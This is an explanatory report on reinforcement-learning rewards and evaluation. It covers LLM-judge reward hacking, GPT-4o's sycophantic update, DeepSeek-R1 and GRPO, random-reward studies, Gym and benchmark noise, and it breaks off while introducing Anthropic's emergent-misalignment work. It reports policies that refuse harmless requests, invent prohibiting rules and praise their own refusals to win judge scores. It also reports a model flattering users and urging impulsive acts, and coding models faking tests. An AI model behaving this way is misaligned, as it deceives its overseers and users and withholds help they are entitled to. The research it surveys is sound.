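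The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had the lowest agreement in the table, yet policies trained with it earned high gold scores. Judges that didn't reason gave most of their policies the maximum score by the end of training, while the gold score fell. Larger judges only delayed this, and a drift penalty did not prevent it. Reasoning judges worked best when they had learned from the gold judge's reasoning and wrote at length, about 980 tokens (short pieces of text) per judgement.

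The high gold scores came from another form of reward hacking. Liu and colleagues read 100 answers from a policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, and all 100 used the same trick. The policy refused a harmless request, invented a rule prohibiting it, and added text praising the refusal as correct. The gold judge gave these answers high scores even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against the trick.

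The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public test in which GPT-4.1 compares answers, this policy won 89.6% of its comparisons with a baseline model. It had only 8 billion parameters, yet it ranked above Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and just below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). It scored only 39.1% on the test's hard prompts. A second policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, used similar tricks and scored 86.2% on the hard prompts, almost the same as o3.

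Both judges that the policy exploited date from 2025, and newer ones may be harder to exploit. But the experiment shows a weakness in using one model to check a policy trained with another. If the judges share a flaw, the policy can exploit it in both, and the measured true reward rises along with the proxy. Liu and colleagues discovered the problem only by reading the answers.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

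Real users can also reward the wrong behaviour. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

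OpenAI trains such models on several reward signals at once, covering whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Changes to how the model used memory and newer data may also have contributed.

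An example with invented scores shows how a useful signal can do this. Suppose a user shares a poor business plan. The primary signal gives honest criticism 0.8 and flattery 0.6, while the signal from the buttons gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If the buttons have a weight of 20% and the primary signal has 80%, criticism earns 0.72 and flattery 0.66. If the buttons have a weight of 40%, criticism earns 0.64 and flattery 0.72, so the policy learns to flatter even though neither signal has changed. Flattery earns more than criticism once the buttons' weight passes about 29%. OpenAI has not published its actual weights, so outsiders cannot check how much the new signal contributed.

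The update generally did well in OpenAI's standard tests of behaviour, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. It also did well in a trial with a small number of users, but the trial relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, users' preferences between answers and how much they used the model. These measures largely repeated the signal OpenAI had just added to the reward, so they were unlikely to reveal that users were rewarding flattery. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users in the trial liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

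By Sunday, 27 April, the company knew something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said that problems with a model's behaviour could in future block a release, even when user trials looked good.

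## DeepSeek-R1: a single check of the final answer as reward

A thumbs-up shows that a user liked an answer, even if the answer was wrong. For some tasks, a program can check correctness directly, by comparing a mathematics solution with a known answer or by running code against a set of tests. A reward based on such a check is called a verifiable reward. The Chinese company DeepSeek used verifiable rewards to train DeepSeek-R1, a language model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek released the model in January 2025, and *Nature* published a revised account of the work that September. By then, other researchers were trying to extend the method beyond mathematics and coding, according to *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (Gibney, 2025).

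### Why DeepSeek gave up learned rewards for reasoning

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives two main reasons for not using a neural reward model on reasoning tasks. In DeepSeek's experience, a language model learns to exploit such a reward model during long training, and retraining the reward model to keep up takes a lot of computing power and complicates the process. When DeepSeek trained with its own reward model for helpfulness, the helpfulness score rose as training continued, while results on Codeforces, a programming-contest site, got worse. Gao and colleagues had measured the same pattern with their gold reward model.

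DeepSeek still used learned rewards for helpfulness and safety, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps in R1's final round of reinforcement learning. Its reasoning training ran for more than 10,000 steps.

For that longer training, DeepSeek used two rewards with equal weight. The accuracy reward is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model gets the format reward for putting its reasoning and answer between the required tags. Neither reward depends on the quality of the reasoning.

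Relying on a check of the final answer limits the choice of tasks. DeepSeek used roughly 80,000 reasoning questions in mathematics, programming, science and logic, but left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to check. The science questions were multiple-choice, with four to eight options, so a model that guesses among four options earns the reward a quarter of the time. For its smaller MiMo-7B model, the electronics company Xiaomi removed both proofs and multiple-choice questions to reduce reward hacking, as *MiMo* (2025) explains. Code tests can also have loopholes, as Anthropic's coding environments later showed.

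### Training R1-Zero

DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, with these two rewards alone. Training started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that had learned only to predict text, and skipped the usual stage of imitating worked examples. At each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps.

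On the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, the share of correct answers rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. Training took about 198 hours on 512 GPUs. DeepSeek puts the cost at $202,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour and excluding the base model.

The answers also grew much longer. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was almost absent early on and became common only after step 8,000. DeepSeek presents this as a reasoning strategy that the model developed on its own. However, at step 8,200 the company doubled the maximum answer length, which it says caused a jump in both accuracy and length. This change may also explain some of the late rise in "wait".

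Since neither reward covered readability, R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to follow and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. For R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model on thousands of readable examples. It also added a reward equal to the share of words in the right language, which slightly reduced performance. R1 scored 79.8% on the same competition, so most of the mathematical gain had come from the simple rewards.

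### One group of eight answers

DeepSeek trained both models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The standard alternative, PPO, trains a second network, usually about as large as the language model, to predict the final reward from a partial answer. This prediction is difficult when the reward comes only at the end, and harder when the model may later discard a mistaken attempt and start again.

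GRPO needs no second network, because the group's average reward serves as the baseline. In a group of $G$ answers, the one with reward $r_i$ gets

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The result, called the advantage, replaces $(R_i - b)$ in the policy gradient. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage.

If one of eight answers is right, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the right answer gets an advantage of $(1 - 0.125)/0.33 \approx +2.65$ and each wrong one gets about −0.38. If four are right, they get +1 each and the other four get −1. If seven are right, they get +0.38 each and the one wrong answer gets −2.65. GRPO therefore gives an answer more weight when its outcome is rarer in the group.

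If the eight answers are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero. A format reward can still give eight wrong answers different rewards, but the model then learns only to use the tags.

*Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) describes this lack of a signal as one of two fundamental limitations of the approach. The other is poor credit assignment, because a single advantage applies to a whole answer, which may be thousands of tokens long.

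GRPO also limits how far each batch of answers can move the policy. DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers at a time and used them for 16 updates, so by the later updates the policy had changed since it wrote them. Let $\rho$ be an answer's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The training program maximises

$$\min\bigl(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\bigr)$$

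minus a small penalty for drifting from a reference model. The clip function replaces any $\rho$ outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearest limit. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, there is no further benefit in making a good answer more likely once its probability has risen by 20%. Many versions apply the limit to each token separately.

In DeepSeek's comparison on mathematics problems, PPO nearly matched GRPO after careful tuning of one setting. GRPO's main advantage is that it uses less memory and computing power.

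### How pretraining makes the reward usable

A network that chose at random among 100,000 tokens would produce a particular three-token answer once in $10^{15}$ attempts on average. The first key in *Montezuma's Revenge* is easy to find by comparison. Pretraining on text makes success far more frequent, and sampling answers in larger groups makes it more likely that at least one is right. At a 1% success rate, only about 8% of groups of eight contain a right answer, but about 47% of groups of 64 do. R1-Zero started with an average of 15.6% on AIME problems. On a problem with that success rate, about 93% of groups of 16 would include a right answer.

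In DeepSeek's early experiments, weaker starting models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters consistently failed to improve on AIME and tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. DeepSeek concluded that the method needs large models, but size can't be the whole explanation. In another DeepSeek experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, while its makers' instruction-tuned version scored 7.9%. Xiaomi's MiMo-7B rose from 32.9% to 56.4% with reinforcement learning alone.

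MiMo-7B's pretraining data included solutions written by other reasoning models. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately add such material for R1-Zero, but found that some web pages in its data contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. Although R1-Zero had no separate stage of imitating worked solutions, its base model was probably trained on many of them.

### Discarding groups and giving partial credit

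DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, trains only on groups with at least one right and one wrong answer. It keeps drawing groups until it has enough of these for a full batch, so that uninformative groups don't dilute the update. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses the same rule to make the comparison within each group meaningful. The model still learns nothing from problems it never solves.

The rule can also waste computation. At a 1% success rate, the program has to draw about 13 groups of eight for each one it can use. At 50%, it can use more than 99% of them. Success rates therefore matter to companies that buy training tasks, as in the case of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 tasks.

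A 99% success rate wastes as many attempts as a 1% success rate. As MiMo-7B improved, the number of problems it solved on every attempt grew. Permanently removing these problems made training unstable, so Xiaomi moved them to a separate pool and drew from it 10% of the time. In a five-step test, training that kept every group ran 2.45 times as fast as training with a basic version of DAPO's rule. Xiaomi recovered most of the lost speed by starting new attempts as soon as others finished and grading answers in parallel, which made training 2.29 times as fast as with the basic version.

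For programming problems, failed attempts don't all have to earn zero. R1's reward required code to pass every test. Xiaomi instead borrowed an idea from the International Olympiad in Informatics, where contestants earn points for solving parts of a problem. It had several models attempt each problem, measured how often their programs passed each test, and sorted the tests into levels of difficulty. It then tried two schemes:

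- **Strict:** a program earns the points for a level only if it passes every test at that level and at all easier levels.
- **Soft:** each test is worth an equal share of its level's points, and a program earns the points for every test it passes.

Suppose five easy tests are worth 0.2 in total, three medium tests 0.3 and two hard tests 0.5. A program that passes all the easy tests, two medium tests and one hard test earns 0.2 under the strict scheme, 0.65 under the soft scheme and nothing under R1's rule.

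Partial credit of this kind isn't potential-based shaping, so it can change which policy is best. Under the soft scheme, a policy that always earns 0.65 does better than one that fully solves the problem half the time and fails every test otherwise. GRPO's rescaling of rewards can make this worse. If seven answers earn the same reward and the eighth earns slightly more, the eighth gets an advantage of +2.65 however small the difference, so passing one extra test can count as much within its group as solving the whole problem.

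### Scoring each step

A process reward model scores every step of a solution, so it can credit good reasoning even when the final answer is wrong. DeepSeek tried this and reported three problems. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Judging whether a step is correct is also hard, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels are too slow to collect at scale. A policy can also learn to exploit a process reward model, as it can any other reward model. DeepSeek found process reward models useful for choosing among finished answers, but not worth the extra computation in training.

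Later work has mostly addressed the second objection. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026), a survey of these methods, describes scorers that judge each step separately and may therefore reward a step that follows from an earlier mistake. For example, a solution might state that 15% of 80 is 8, then correctly subtract 8 from 80 to get 72. Such a scorer may reward the subtraction, even though 15% of 80 is 12 and the result should be 68.

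Newer scorers make each step's reward depend on all the steps before it, or adjust the reward using estimates for later steps. Others write a critique, which makes the judgement easier for people to check. These changes should make the scores more accurate, but DeepSeek's third objection still stands because the scorer is still a neural network that a policy can learn to fool. Even the reasoning judges that Liu and colleagues tested rewarded invented rules and unnecessary refusals.

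### A reward for every token

Xiaomi's later model MiMo-V2-Flash gets feedback on every token, so nobody has to define a step. According to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), the company first trained a set of teacher models, each specialised in a field such as mathematics, coding or web search. The student model then wrote its own answers, and each token $y_t$ received the advantage

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{student}}(y_t)} + \alpha A$$

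where both probabilities take into account the question and the answer so far, $A$ is the ordinary advantage based on the final result, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. If the student gave a token a probability of 20% and the teacher gives it 60%, the first term is $\log 3 \approx 1.1$. If the student gave it 50% and the teacher gives it 5%, the term is about −2.3. The student gets this feedback even when every answer in a group is wrong.

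| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| BrowseComp (web search) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 90.1 | 90.1 (the student itself) | 86.2 |

The student roughly matched its teachers in mathematics and coding, but it closed only about a third of the gap in web search and got worse at creative writing. The method also needs a good teacher. The best teachers in mathematics and coding were themselves trained with reinforcement learning, so somebody still had to solve the sparse-reward problem once.

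A model can learn much better by imitating a stronger model than by exploring alone. DeepSeek compared two models with 32 billion parameters. The one trained with reinforcement learning scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, while the one trained to imitate R1's written answers scored 72.6%.

### When random rewards worked

A model can improve during training even when its rewards are random, so improvement alone doesn't show that the reward taught it something. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues rewarded answers at random. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, gained 21.4 percentage points this way on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. With correct rewards, it gained 29.1 points. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that Qwen models also improved when rewarded only for format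 or for wrong answers.

The effect did not carry over to other model families. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse. Even Qwen's gains largely disappeared on the AIME problems from 2025, which are newer than the model.

Random rewards should have no effect on average, because they raise the probability of each answer as often as they lower it. GRPO's limit on how far probabilities can move may explain why they do have one. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with a probability of 1% reaches the upper limit at 1.2%, while a token at 90% would reach it at 108%, which is impossible. The limit therefore cuts off increases for rare tokens but not for common ones, so training on random rewards can strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Shao and colleagues argue that in Qwen2.5-Math it strengthens a habit of reasoning in the style of computer code, which works well on these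 problems. R1's first round of reinforcement learning used $\varepsilon = 10$, which would make this effect much weaker.

A second explanation is that Qwen had seen the test problems during pretraining. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a benchmark without such contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* suggests that meaningless rewards lead the model to retrieve memorised answers instead of reasoning. This fits the poor results on AIME 2025, which would be harder to explain if Qwen had learned to reason better in general.

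Other work attributes the gains to the strength of the starting model. According to *Checking the Checkers*, one study calculated that the bias from the limit is too small to explain the gains, and found that some models outside the Qwen family also improved. Prompts may also matter. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that some experiments left out the usual instruction to box the final answer, and that such changes can greatly affect Qwen-Math's score before training. If a model starts with a low score because of its formatting, part of the later gain may only reflect better formatting.

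*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tested the roles of the model and the prompt more directly, using OLMo 2. Two versions of the model changed by different amounts when trained on identical answers with identical random rewards. Another test used strings of random tokens as questions, and the results differed sharply depending on whether the prompt also included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. This suggests the prompt can bring out useful behaviour, which random updates then sometimes reinforce.

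The studies differ in their models, prompts and limits, so the cause remains unsettled. The contamination result matters most for judging R1. DeepSeek removed about six million texts from its pretraining data because they overlapped with mathematics tests, but it acknowledges that its filter could not catch paraphrased problems. R1 solved 75% of the AIME problems from 2025, which is better evidence of real ability than its score on the 2024 problems because the 2025 competition was held after the model's release.

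### New abilities or more reliable ones

Even a real improvement could mean only that the model has become more reliable at what it could already do. Researchers test this with pass@$k$, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* describes an influential 2025 study, which found that standard training often raises pass@1 but does not raise pass@$k$ for large $k$, and sometimes lowers it.

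An invented example shows how both can happen. Before training, a model solves problem A 5% of the time and problem B 1% of the time. After training, it solves A 80% of the time and never solves B. Its average success rate on one attempt has risen from 3% to 40%. But with 256 attempts per problem, the original model would almost certainly solve A and have a 92% chance of solving B, while the trained model can solve only A.

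However, pass@$k$ can count lucky guesses as successes. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. A success at large $k$ therefore doesn't necessarily show that the model can reach the answer by reasoning.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied which parts of an answer training changes. They compared Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, with a version they trained using GRPO. The base model generated each answer, but wherever the two models had different most likely tokens, the researchers inserted the trained model's token. They also tried simpler changes to the base model and tested all these methods on 120 AIME problems.

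| Method | Solved on one attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same opening, then the base model's own top choice at disagreements | 14.7% |
| Trained model's choice at disagreements | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, but these recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35%. The base model therefore already had most of the ability to carry out the reasoning. But the trained model's tokens nearly doubled the length of the answers, and using the base model's own top choices at the same points helped much less.

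Zhang and colleagues also tested whether training simply makes likely answers more likely. They raised the base model's probabilities to the fourth power, which would turn a 60–40 split between two answers into about 84–16. On MATH-500, this raised the score from 71.1% to 73.5%, while reinforcement learning reached 84.4%. On AIME, it gave no consistent improvement. The sampling procedure also left more of the AIME answers unfinished, so the results may partly reflect a weakness in the procedure and not only in the explanation.

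Training made the answers less varied. With 256 attempts per problem, the trained model solved 61.4% of the AIME problems, while the mixture of the two models solved 67.5%. The mixture runs both models for every token, so it uses more computing power per attempt. With 16 attempts, the trained model still solved more problems than the base model, 40% compared with 30%.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* attributes this limit to the lack of a reward signal on problems the model never solves, which are the ones that would require something new. The paper proposes training with a curriculum to help the model reach problems it could not solve at first.

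Suppose a hard problem requires four skills, and the base model applies each correctly 5% of the time. It will solve the problem about once in 160,000 attempts, so 256 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If training on easier problems raises the success rate for each skill to 60%, the model will solve the hard problem 13% of the time. Measured by pass@256, it has gained a new ability, although it already had a little of every skill involved. Part of the dispute is therefore about whether reliably combining existing skills counts as a new ability.

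## OpenAI Gym: shared environments and reproducible results

Like the studies of random rewards, papers on games and simulated robots in the mid-2010s were hard to compare because they often used different versions of the same task. OpenAI Gym, released as a public beta in April 2016, offered a shared collection of environments with a common interface.

### Too few benchmarks and no standard versions

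In its launch post, OpenAI said two problems were slowing research. The first was a shortage of good benchmarks. Large labelled data sets had driven progress in image recognition, and the closest equivalent for reinforcement learning would be a large and varied collection of environments. The existing open collections lacked variety and were often hard to set up. The second was that papers did not use standard versions of environments, even though a small change to the reward function or the available actions can make a task much harder.

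The course of 20 forks shows how large this effect can be. With two paths at each fork, random play reaches the finish about once in a million attempts. If another laboratory's version adds one dead end at each fork, random play succeeds about once in 3.5 billion attempts ($3^{20}$). Both laboratories' papers might describe the task as a course of 20 forks, even though random play needs more than 3,000 times as many attempts to finish the second version.

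The Arcade Learning Environment (2013) turned Atari games, run in an emulator of the original console, into reinforcement learning tasks. Shortly before Gym, rllab did something similar for simulated robots. *OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016) aimed to combine the best parts of such collections in one convenient package. Gym's first release included the Atari games, simulated robots, the board game Go, classic problems such as balancing a pole on a cart, and exercises such as adding long numbers.

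### Reset and step

A training program controls a Gym environment with two commands. The `reset` command starts an episode and returns the first observation. The `step` command takes an action and returns the next observation, the reward, a flag that shows whether the episode is over, and some extra information. The program repeats `step` until the episode ends. These shared commands let a researcher try the same learning method on many tasks with few changes to the code. Gym leaves the design of the agent open because some methods learn after every step and others learn from large batches.

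Every environment has a version number in its name. If its behaviour changes, the number goes up, so CartPole-v0 becomes CartPole-v1, and readers can see that scores on the two are not comparable.

OpenAI also set up a website for sharing results, but chose not to run a traditional leaderboard. Reinforcement learning benchmarks usually had no hidden test set, so researchers could tune an agent to the same task used to score it. Brockman and colleagues asked users to submit their source code and a written description so others could reproduce the result and judge whether the method was general. They also wanted comparisons to include how much practice an agent needed, because a laboratory can often raise the final score by using more computing power.

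Gymnasium, the maintained successor to Gym, separates two reasons for an episode to end that Gym had not clearly distinguished (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, *Gymnasium*, 2024). An episode terminates when the agent reaches a final state, such as success or failure, and is truncated when time runs out.

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for every step that it keeps a pole upright, with a discount factor of 0.99. If it can balance the pole forever, its expected return is $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. When a time limit ends the episode, a program that treats the cutoff as a fall will train its value estimate for the last step toward 1. A program that accounts for the time limit will train it toward $1 + 0.99 \times 100 = 100$. Two implementations of the same method can therefore learn different values from the same environment.

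### A simulator that needed a licence

Gym was free, but its simulated robots depended on MuJoCo, a proprietary physics simulator. OpenAI's launch post mentioned free trial licences, but four years later *robo-gym* (2020) still described the licence costs as prohibitive. *Comparing Popular Simulation Environments in the Scope of Robotics and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that its researchers could not get the academic licence required to run MuJoCo in a Docker container, which packages a program with the other software it needs so that it is easier to run elsewhere.

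After users complained, OpenAI released Roboschool, which used the open-source physics engine Bullet and included free alternatives to eight of the MuJoCo environments. But OpenAI changed the tasks to make the movement more realistic. One walking robot moved more slowly, a four-legged one was heavier, and the humanoid's reward subtracted a more realistic penalty for energy use. Researchers therefore couldn't use Roboschool scores to confirm or refute published MuJoCo scores.

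DeepMind bought MuJoCo in October 2021 and made the compiled program free, as Tassa, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues (2021) announced in *Opening up a physics simulator for robotics*. It released the full source code in May 2022. In *Open-sourcing MuJoCo*, which announced that release, Tassa and Tunyasuvunakool (2022) point out that users can't modify closed simulators and find them hard to understand, even when they are free. Open simulators from universities have a different weakness, because their developers graduate and leave.

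Access to the source code also helps researchers detect reward hacking. Tassa and colleagues note that simulators designed for games or films sometimes take shortcuts with physics, which a learning agent can quickly find and exploit. If a robot develops a surprisingly fast gait, a researcher with the source code can check whether the gait depends on such a shortcut.

### Ten runs of the same program

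Sharing an environment does not make results reliable. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, tested several standard methods on Gym's robot tasks. In one experiment, they trained TRPO, a policy-gradient method related to PPO, ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, changing only the random seed. The seed is a number that determines the network's initial weights and the random choices in training.

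They then divided the ten runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked like results from different methods, and a standard significance test gave a p-value of 0.0016. If a paper had labelled one curve "old method" and the other "new method", readers would probably have thought the new method was better. Ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways, so one striking division shows that such a gap can occur but not how often. An earlier paper, *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017), reported similar differences and noted that several known codebases included a search for the best random seed.

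Scores also depended on the implementation and the size of the policy network. With the same settings, three public implementations of TRPO scored 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah. On Hopper, the one-legged robot, a larger policy network reduced PPO's score from 2,790 to 61.

The choice of task could even reverse the ranking of methods:

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 5,037 | 1,632 |
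| ACKTR | 3,888 | 2,546 |
| PPO | 3,043 | 2,715 |
| TRPO | 1,255 | 2,965 |

A paper that tested only HalfCheetah would have put DDPG first, while one that tested only Hopper would have put it last.

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best, but DDPG failed to learn HalfCheetah when Henderson and colleagues scaled the rewards to less than a hundredth of their original size. In Swimmer, where a simulated body has to swim forward, an agent could earn about 130 points by curling up and flailing. Its learning curve looked successful, so Henderson and colleagues recommend showing videos of the trained agent along with its score.

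Fixing the random seed makes a run repeatable, which helps with finding bugs, but it doesn't show whether the method works in general. *GzDRL* (2026), which describes an open environment based on the Gazebo robot simulator, compared fixed and varied seeds on a hovering task. Five PPO runs with the same seed produced identical learning curves, while five with different seeds varied widely. A claim about a method therefore has to hold for seeds that weren't specially chosen.

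### How many runs are enough

Running more seeds takes a lot of compute. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, cite an estimate that five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games take over 1,000 days on one GPU. They studied Atari 100k, a benchmark that needs less compute, with 26 games and only two to three hours of play allowed in each. Most published results on it came from three or five runs.

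Agarwal and colleagues ran five methods 100 times on every game. They drew smaller sets of runs at random to see what a typical paper might have reported. Papers usually summarized results with the median score across games, which took about 50 to 100 runs to estimate reliably. Even when they compared two sets of 100 runs of the same method, one median could be 20% higher than the other by chance.

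Some comparisons also used different scoring rules. The published score for the method CURL relied on a kind of maximum, which tends to be higher than the average score at the end of training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored a rival method, DER, in the same way, its score was far higher than CURL's published one. Their own runs strongly suggested that DER was better, although the published scores had put CURL ahead.

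Since few laboratories can afford 100 runs, Agarwal and colleagues recommend a summary that needs fewer. The interquartile mean discards the lowest quarter and the highest quarter of all scores and averages the rest. Suppose eight scores, on a scale where the average human gets 1, are

$$0.1,\ 0.2,\ 0.4,\ 0.5,\ 0.7,\ 0.8,\ 0.9,\ 12$$

The ordinary mean is 1.95, almost entirely because of the last score. The median and the interquartile mean are both 0.6. If the three lowest scores fall to zero, the median stays at 0.6, but the interquartile mean falls to 0.5.

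They also recommend reporting a range instead of a single number. To calculate it, a program repeatedly draws a new set of runs from the existing ones, allowing repeats, and computes the summary each time. The range is the middle 95% of the results. This worked well with ten runs per game, but with three it made the results look more certain than they were.

When Agarwal and colleagues applied these tools to published results on the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robot tasks, most methods did not consistently beat the ones they were reported to improve on. On Procgen, a set of 16 games, one method reported as an improvement had only a 40–50% chance of beating its predecessor on a randomly chosen game.

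### When the average hides the failures

An error range for the average score does not show how much individual runs differ. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO and SAC 100 times each on 59 simulated control tasks. On a task where the agent must swing a pendulum upright, 30% of the PPO runs failed. The usual error bars did not extend low enough to include the scores of these failed runs.

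An example with invented scores shows why. If 70 runs score 800 and 30 score 0, the average is 560, which is far from every run's score. The standard deviation is about 367, so a band of one standard deviation around the average spans 193 to 927 and excludes every failed run. The standard error is only 37, and it would shrink further with more runs even if 30% of them still failed.

Tanaka and Mahmood instead measure the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles as a share of the possible score range. They compared four methods on the 21 tasks where all four had some success. The average gap was 29% for PPO, 20% for SAC, 18% for TD-MPC2 and 12% for TD-MPC. The last two methods learn to predict the effects of their actions. Tanaka and Mahmood suggest a limit of 5% because that was the largest gap in their tests of ordinary supervised learning. They admit that the choice of percentiles has no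 theoretical basis. The measure also works best with many runs, which are usually too expensive for large language models.

The right measure depends on its purpose. A researcher comparing two methods needs to know how uncertain the averages are, while an engineer who can train a robot only once needs to know how often training fails.

### Thirty questions

The same problem reappeared with language models. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine publicly available models on mathematics problems with 20 random seeds each. They did not retrain the models, so the seed affected only how each model generated its answers, but scores still varied by 5 to 15 percentage points.

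Much of this is expected from such a small test. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points. If a model has a 30% chance of solving each problem, chance alone gives its score a standard deviation of 8.4 points. Averaging ten attempts at the whole test reduces this to 2.6 points, and Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten.

Computers and software also affected the results. One model's score differed by up to 8 points between five computing clusters, even after averaging over several seeds. A different model scored 22.2% with one evaluation program and 17.7% with another.

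Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested many published models under the same conditions. The table shows some of the average scores. The first four rows show a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 and three versions of it given further reinforcement learning. The last two show a Qwen mathematics model before and after reinforcement learning.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
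| R1-Distill 1.5B | 28.7% | 22.3% | 84.9% |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9% | 21.3% | 85.1% |
| STILL-3 | 34.7% | 24.0% | 86.6% |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 30.3% | 87.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.7% | 8.7% | 64.3% |
| Oat-Zero-7B | 28.0% | 8.8% | 79.4% |

Open-RS1's developers had reported large gains for it and its sister models, but the retest found no significant improvement. Of the models built from this version of R1-Distill, only DeepScaleR improved robustly across the tests.

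The paper also counts STILL-3 as showing no significant improvement, but the evidence for that is less clear. Its 6-point lead on AIME 2024 is about the size of the variation between single runs. But the scores are averages of ten runs, and the lead is about 2.6 times its standard error, so the choice of seeds probably doesn't explain it. A stronger reason for doubt is that the lead shrinks to 1.7 points on AIME 2025. Running more seeds only reduces the noise in a model's score on the 30 problems tested, without showing how it would do on others.

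Reinforcement learning helped the Qwen model more, at least on the older tests. Oat-Zero gained 15 points on MATH-500 and 7 on AIME 2024 but almost nothing on AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret this pattern as overfitting. Random rewards had raised the same model's MATH-500 score by more, so even a large and repeatable gain on that test is weak evidence that the model learned to reason from the reward.

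## Anthropic's private coding environments and the attempts to repeat its finding

In November 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that a language model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks also misbehaved in unrelated situations. Researchers who doubt a published result on HalfCheetah can download the environment and rerun the experiment, but outsiders could not rerun Anthropic's because they have neither Claude's weights nor the coding environments, which came from Anthropic's own training system.

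### From faked tests to sabotage

The Anthropic paper, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* by MacDiarmid and colleagues, is about emergent misalignment. This occurs when training a model in one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in other ways that nobody trained. Earlier researchers had produced it by training models on examples of insecure code, whereas MacDiarmid and colleagues used reinforcement learning on tasks whose graders had loopholes.

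Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, describe the procedure, which they rebuilt with open models:

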